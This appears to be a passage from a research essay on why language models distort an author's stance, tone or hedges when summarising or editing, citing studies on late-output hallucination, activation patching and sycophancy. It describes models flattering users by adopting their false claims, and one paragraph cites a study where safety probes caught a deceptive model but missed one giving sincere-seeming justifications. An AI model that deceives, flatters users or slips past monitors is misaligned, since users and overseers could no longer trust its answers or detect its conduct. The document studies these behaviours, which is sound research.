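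That suggests memory seldom overrode the text, but it had few chances to, because news articles rarely contradict what a model remembers. The larger category also groups errors by their content rather than their cause. The sentence that reversed the perks and cons of self-driving cars would belong in it whether the model had misread the negation or was biased towards the cars.

The errors in text simplification, which is closer to editing, followed a different pattern. Of 100 errors, 49 inserted new information and 49 replaced something in the original, with a few doing both. More than 90% of the replacements substantially changed the main idea. Asking a model to rewrite a text rather than shorten it may therefore give it more chances to add its own material.

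Lapses also become more common towards the end of a long output. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divided long summaries into fifths and scored how well the source supported each fifth. With sources of about 7,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 0.74 over the first four fifths and 0.64 in the last. The pattern appeared in three of the four models tested and was mostly absent in the fourth, Mistral-7B.

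Llama also gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one, while Mistral treated all three about equally. The researchers suggest that as a summary grows, the model relies more on its own words and less on the source. This evidence is only a correlation, but the effect of one remedy supports their explanation. When Llama summarised the source in chunks and merged the results, the drop at the end shrank from about 10 points to 2. Dividing up the work shouldn't remove a preference for particular conclusions, so most of this drop looks like a lapse in processing.

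Some of the decline may come from the scoring, which compared each claim with one source sentence at a time, so a closing sentence that fairly sums up several paragraphs would score poorly. Scores for human-written summaries did recover towards the end, but these were news summaries, which seldom finish with a general conclusion. The decline matters for editing because essays often state their position in the conclusion, by which point a model has the most text of its own to follow. If a model loses the author's stance because its attention to the source declines, moving the conclusion to the start of the essay should help preserve it. A model with a strong preference for the opposite view would probably change the conclusion in either position.

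### From facts to stance and tone

The method is the most useful thing to carry over to editing. Researchers could find a draft whose stance a model keeps under one request and loses under another, then patch hidden states between the two runs layer by layer. If patching restored the stance well before the layers that choose the new words, they would know that the rival signal enters early. They would also need a control like the swapped letters, such as a draft that argues the opposite view, to distinguish changing the author's stance from correctly expressing a different one.

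Tone and degree of certainty would be harder to trace than a multiple-choice answer, which is a single letter whose score researchers can follow through every layer. An angry tone is spread over many words, and a model can express doubt with "perhaps", "might" or a whole clause. Fewer studies have looked at features like these. One experiment showed that steering can make replies respect a sender's wish for recognition, and another showed that models' own opinions can influence their advice, but neither located a conflict during a rewrite. Most of the detailed tracing has also used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones people normally use for editing.

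Another difference is that a model may have no basis for marking its edit as an error. The signal Pandey describes distinguishes false statements from true ones, but "America is not ready" is no more false than "Perhaps America is not ready", and it would be better by the standards of many style guides. If a model has learned from training that good editing means confident prose, it could represent the author's doubt accurately and still treat deleting "perhaps" as an improvement.

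If a model doesn't treat deleting an author's doubt as a mistake, researchers who look for signs of internal conflict would find none and might wrongly conclude that the model had missed the doubt. Probes for deception had a similar problem in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), where they caught a deceptive model but missed one that generated sincere-seeming justifications for its conduct. A probe for the author's doubt would be more informative than a probe for conflict, because a model that understood the doubt has to encode it whether or not it treats the deletion as a mistake.

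### A motive or a competition?

Many researchers explain sycophancy as approval-seeking, which models learn because people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer a different explanation. Models need to revise their answers when they receive new information, and on this view a sycophantic model gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight as evidence.

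In a later study, two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) answered factual questions accompanied by a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was only the user's belief. When the user and a source presented as trustworthy supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. The seven small models in the earlier study had ignored a user's claimed expertise, so models may become sensitive to the quality of evidence as they become more capable.

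Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases, they told them that scores depended only on correctness. The user's false belief had about the same influence each time, which is hard to explain if the models were seeking approval in that conversation. Approval during training could still have created a habit that continues when the user won't see the answer. The models also followed unsupported claims more often when the claims came from the user than when they came from a neutral third party, so the user has some special influence.

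Reducing sycophancy also made models less likely to accept good corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's answer 21 per cent of the time and a trustworthy source's 27 per cent of the time, compared with 78 and 98 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of the suggested answers were correct, so Opus was rejecting correct answers as well as wrong ones. In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened useful updating. Training an editing model to resist its users' mistakes might therefore also make it more likely to overrule their unusual claims.

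"Override" is best understood as describing competition between signals, not motives. For example, a strong memory that Warsaw is the capital of Poland can override a text that says otherwise, without involving any preference about what the capital should be. A competing signal counts as a motive, even in the limited sense of a trained disposition, only if it also pushes the model in the same direction across different drafts and wordings. The large drop in sycophancy after new post-training suggests that training can shape such a disposition. But rephrasing a question had a 95-point effect, which suggests that conflicts between text and memory often don't reflect a stable disposition.

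The same approach could help explain why a model removes a hedge. Researchers could give the model two drafts that contain the same cautious claim, one stating it as the author's own view and the other attributing it to a respected authority. A model that gives an author's word too little weight as evidence should preserve the caution better in the second draft, while one that favours confident prose should remove it from both.
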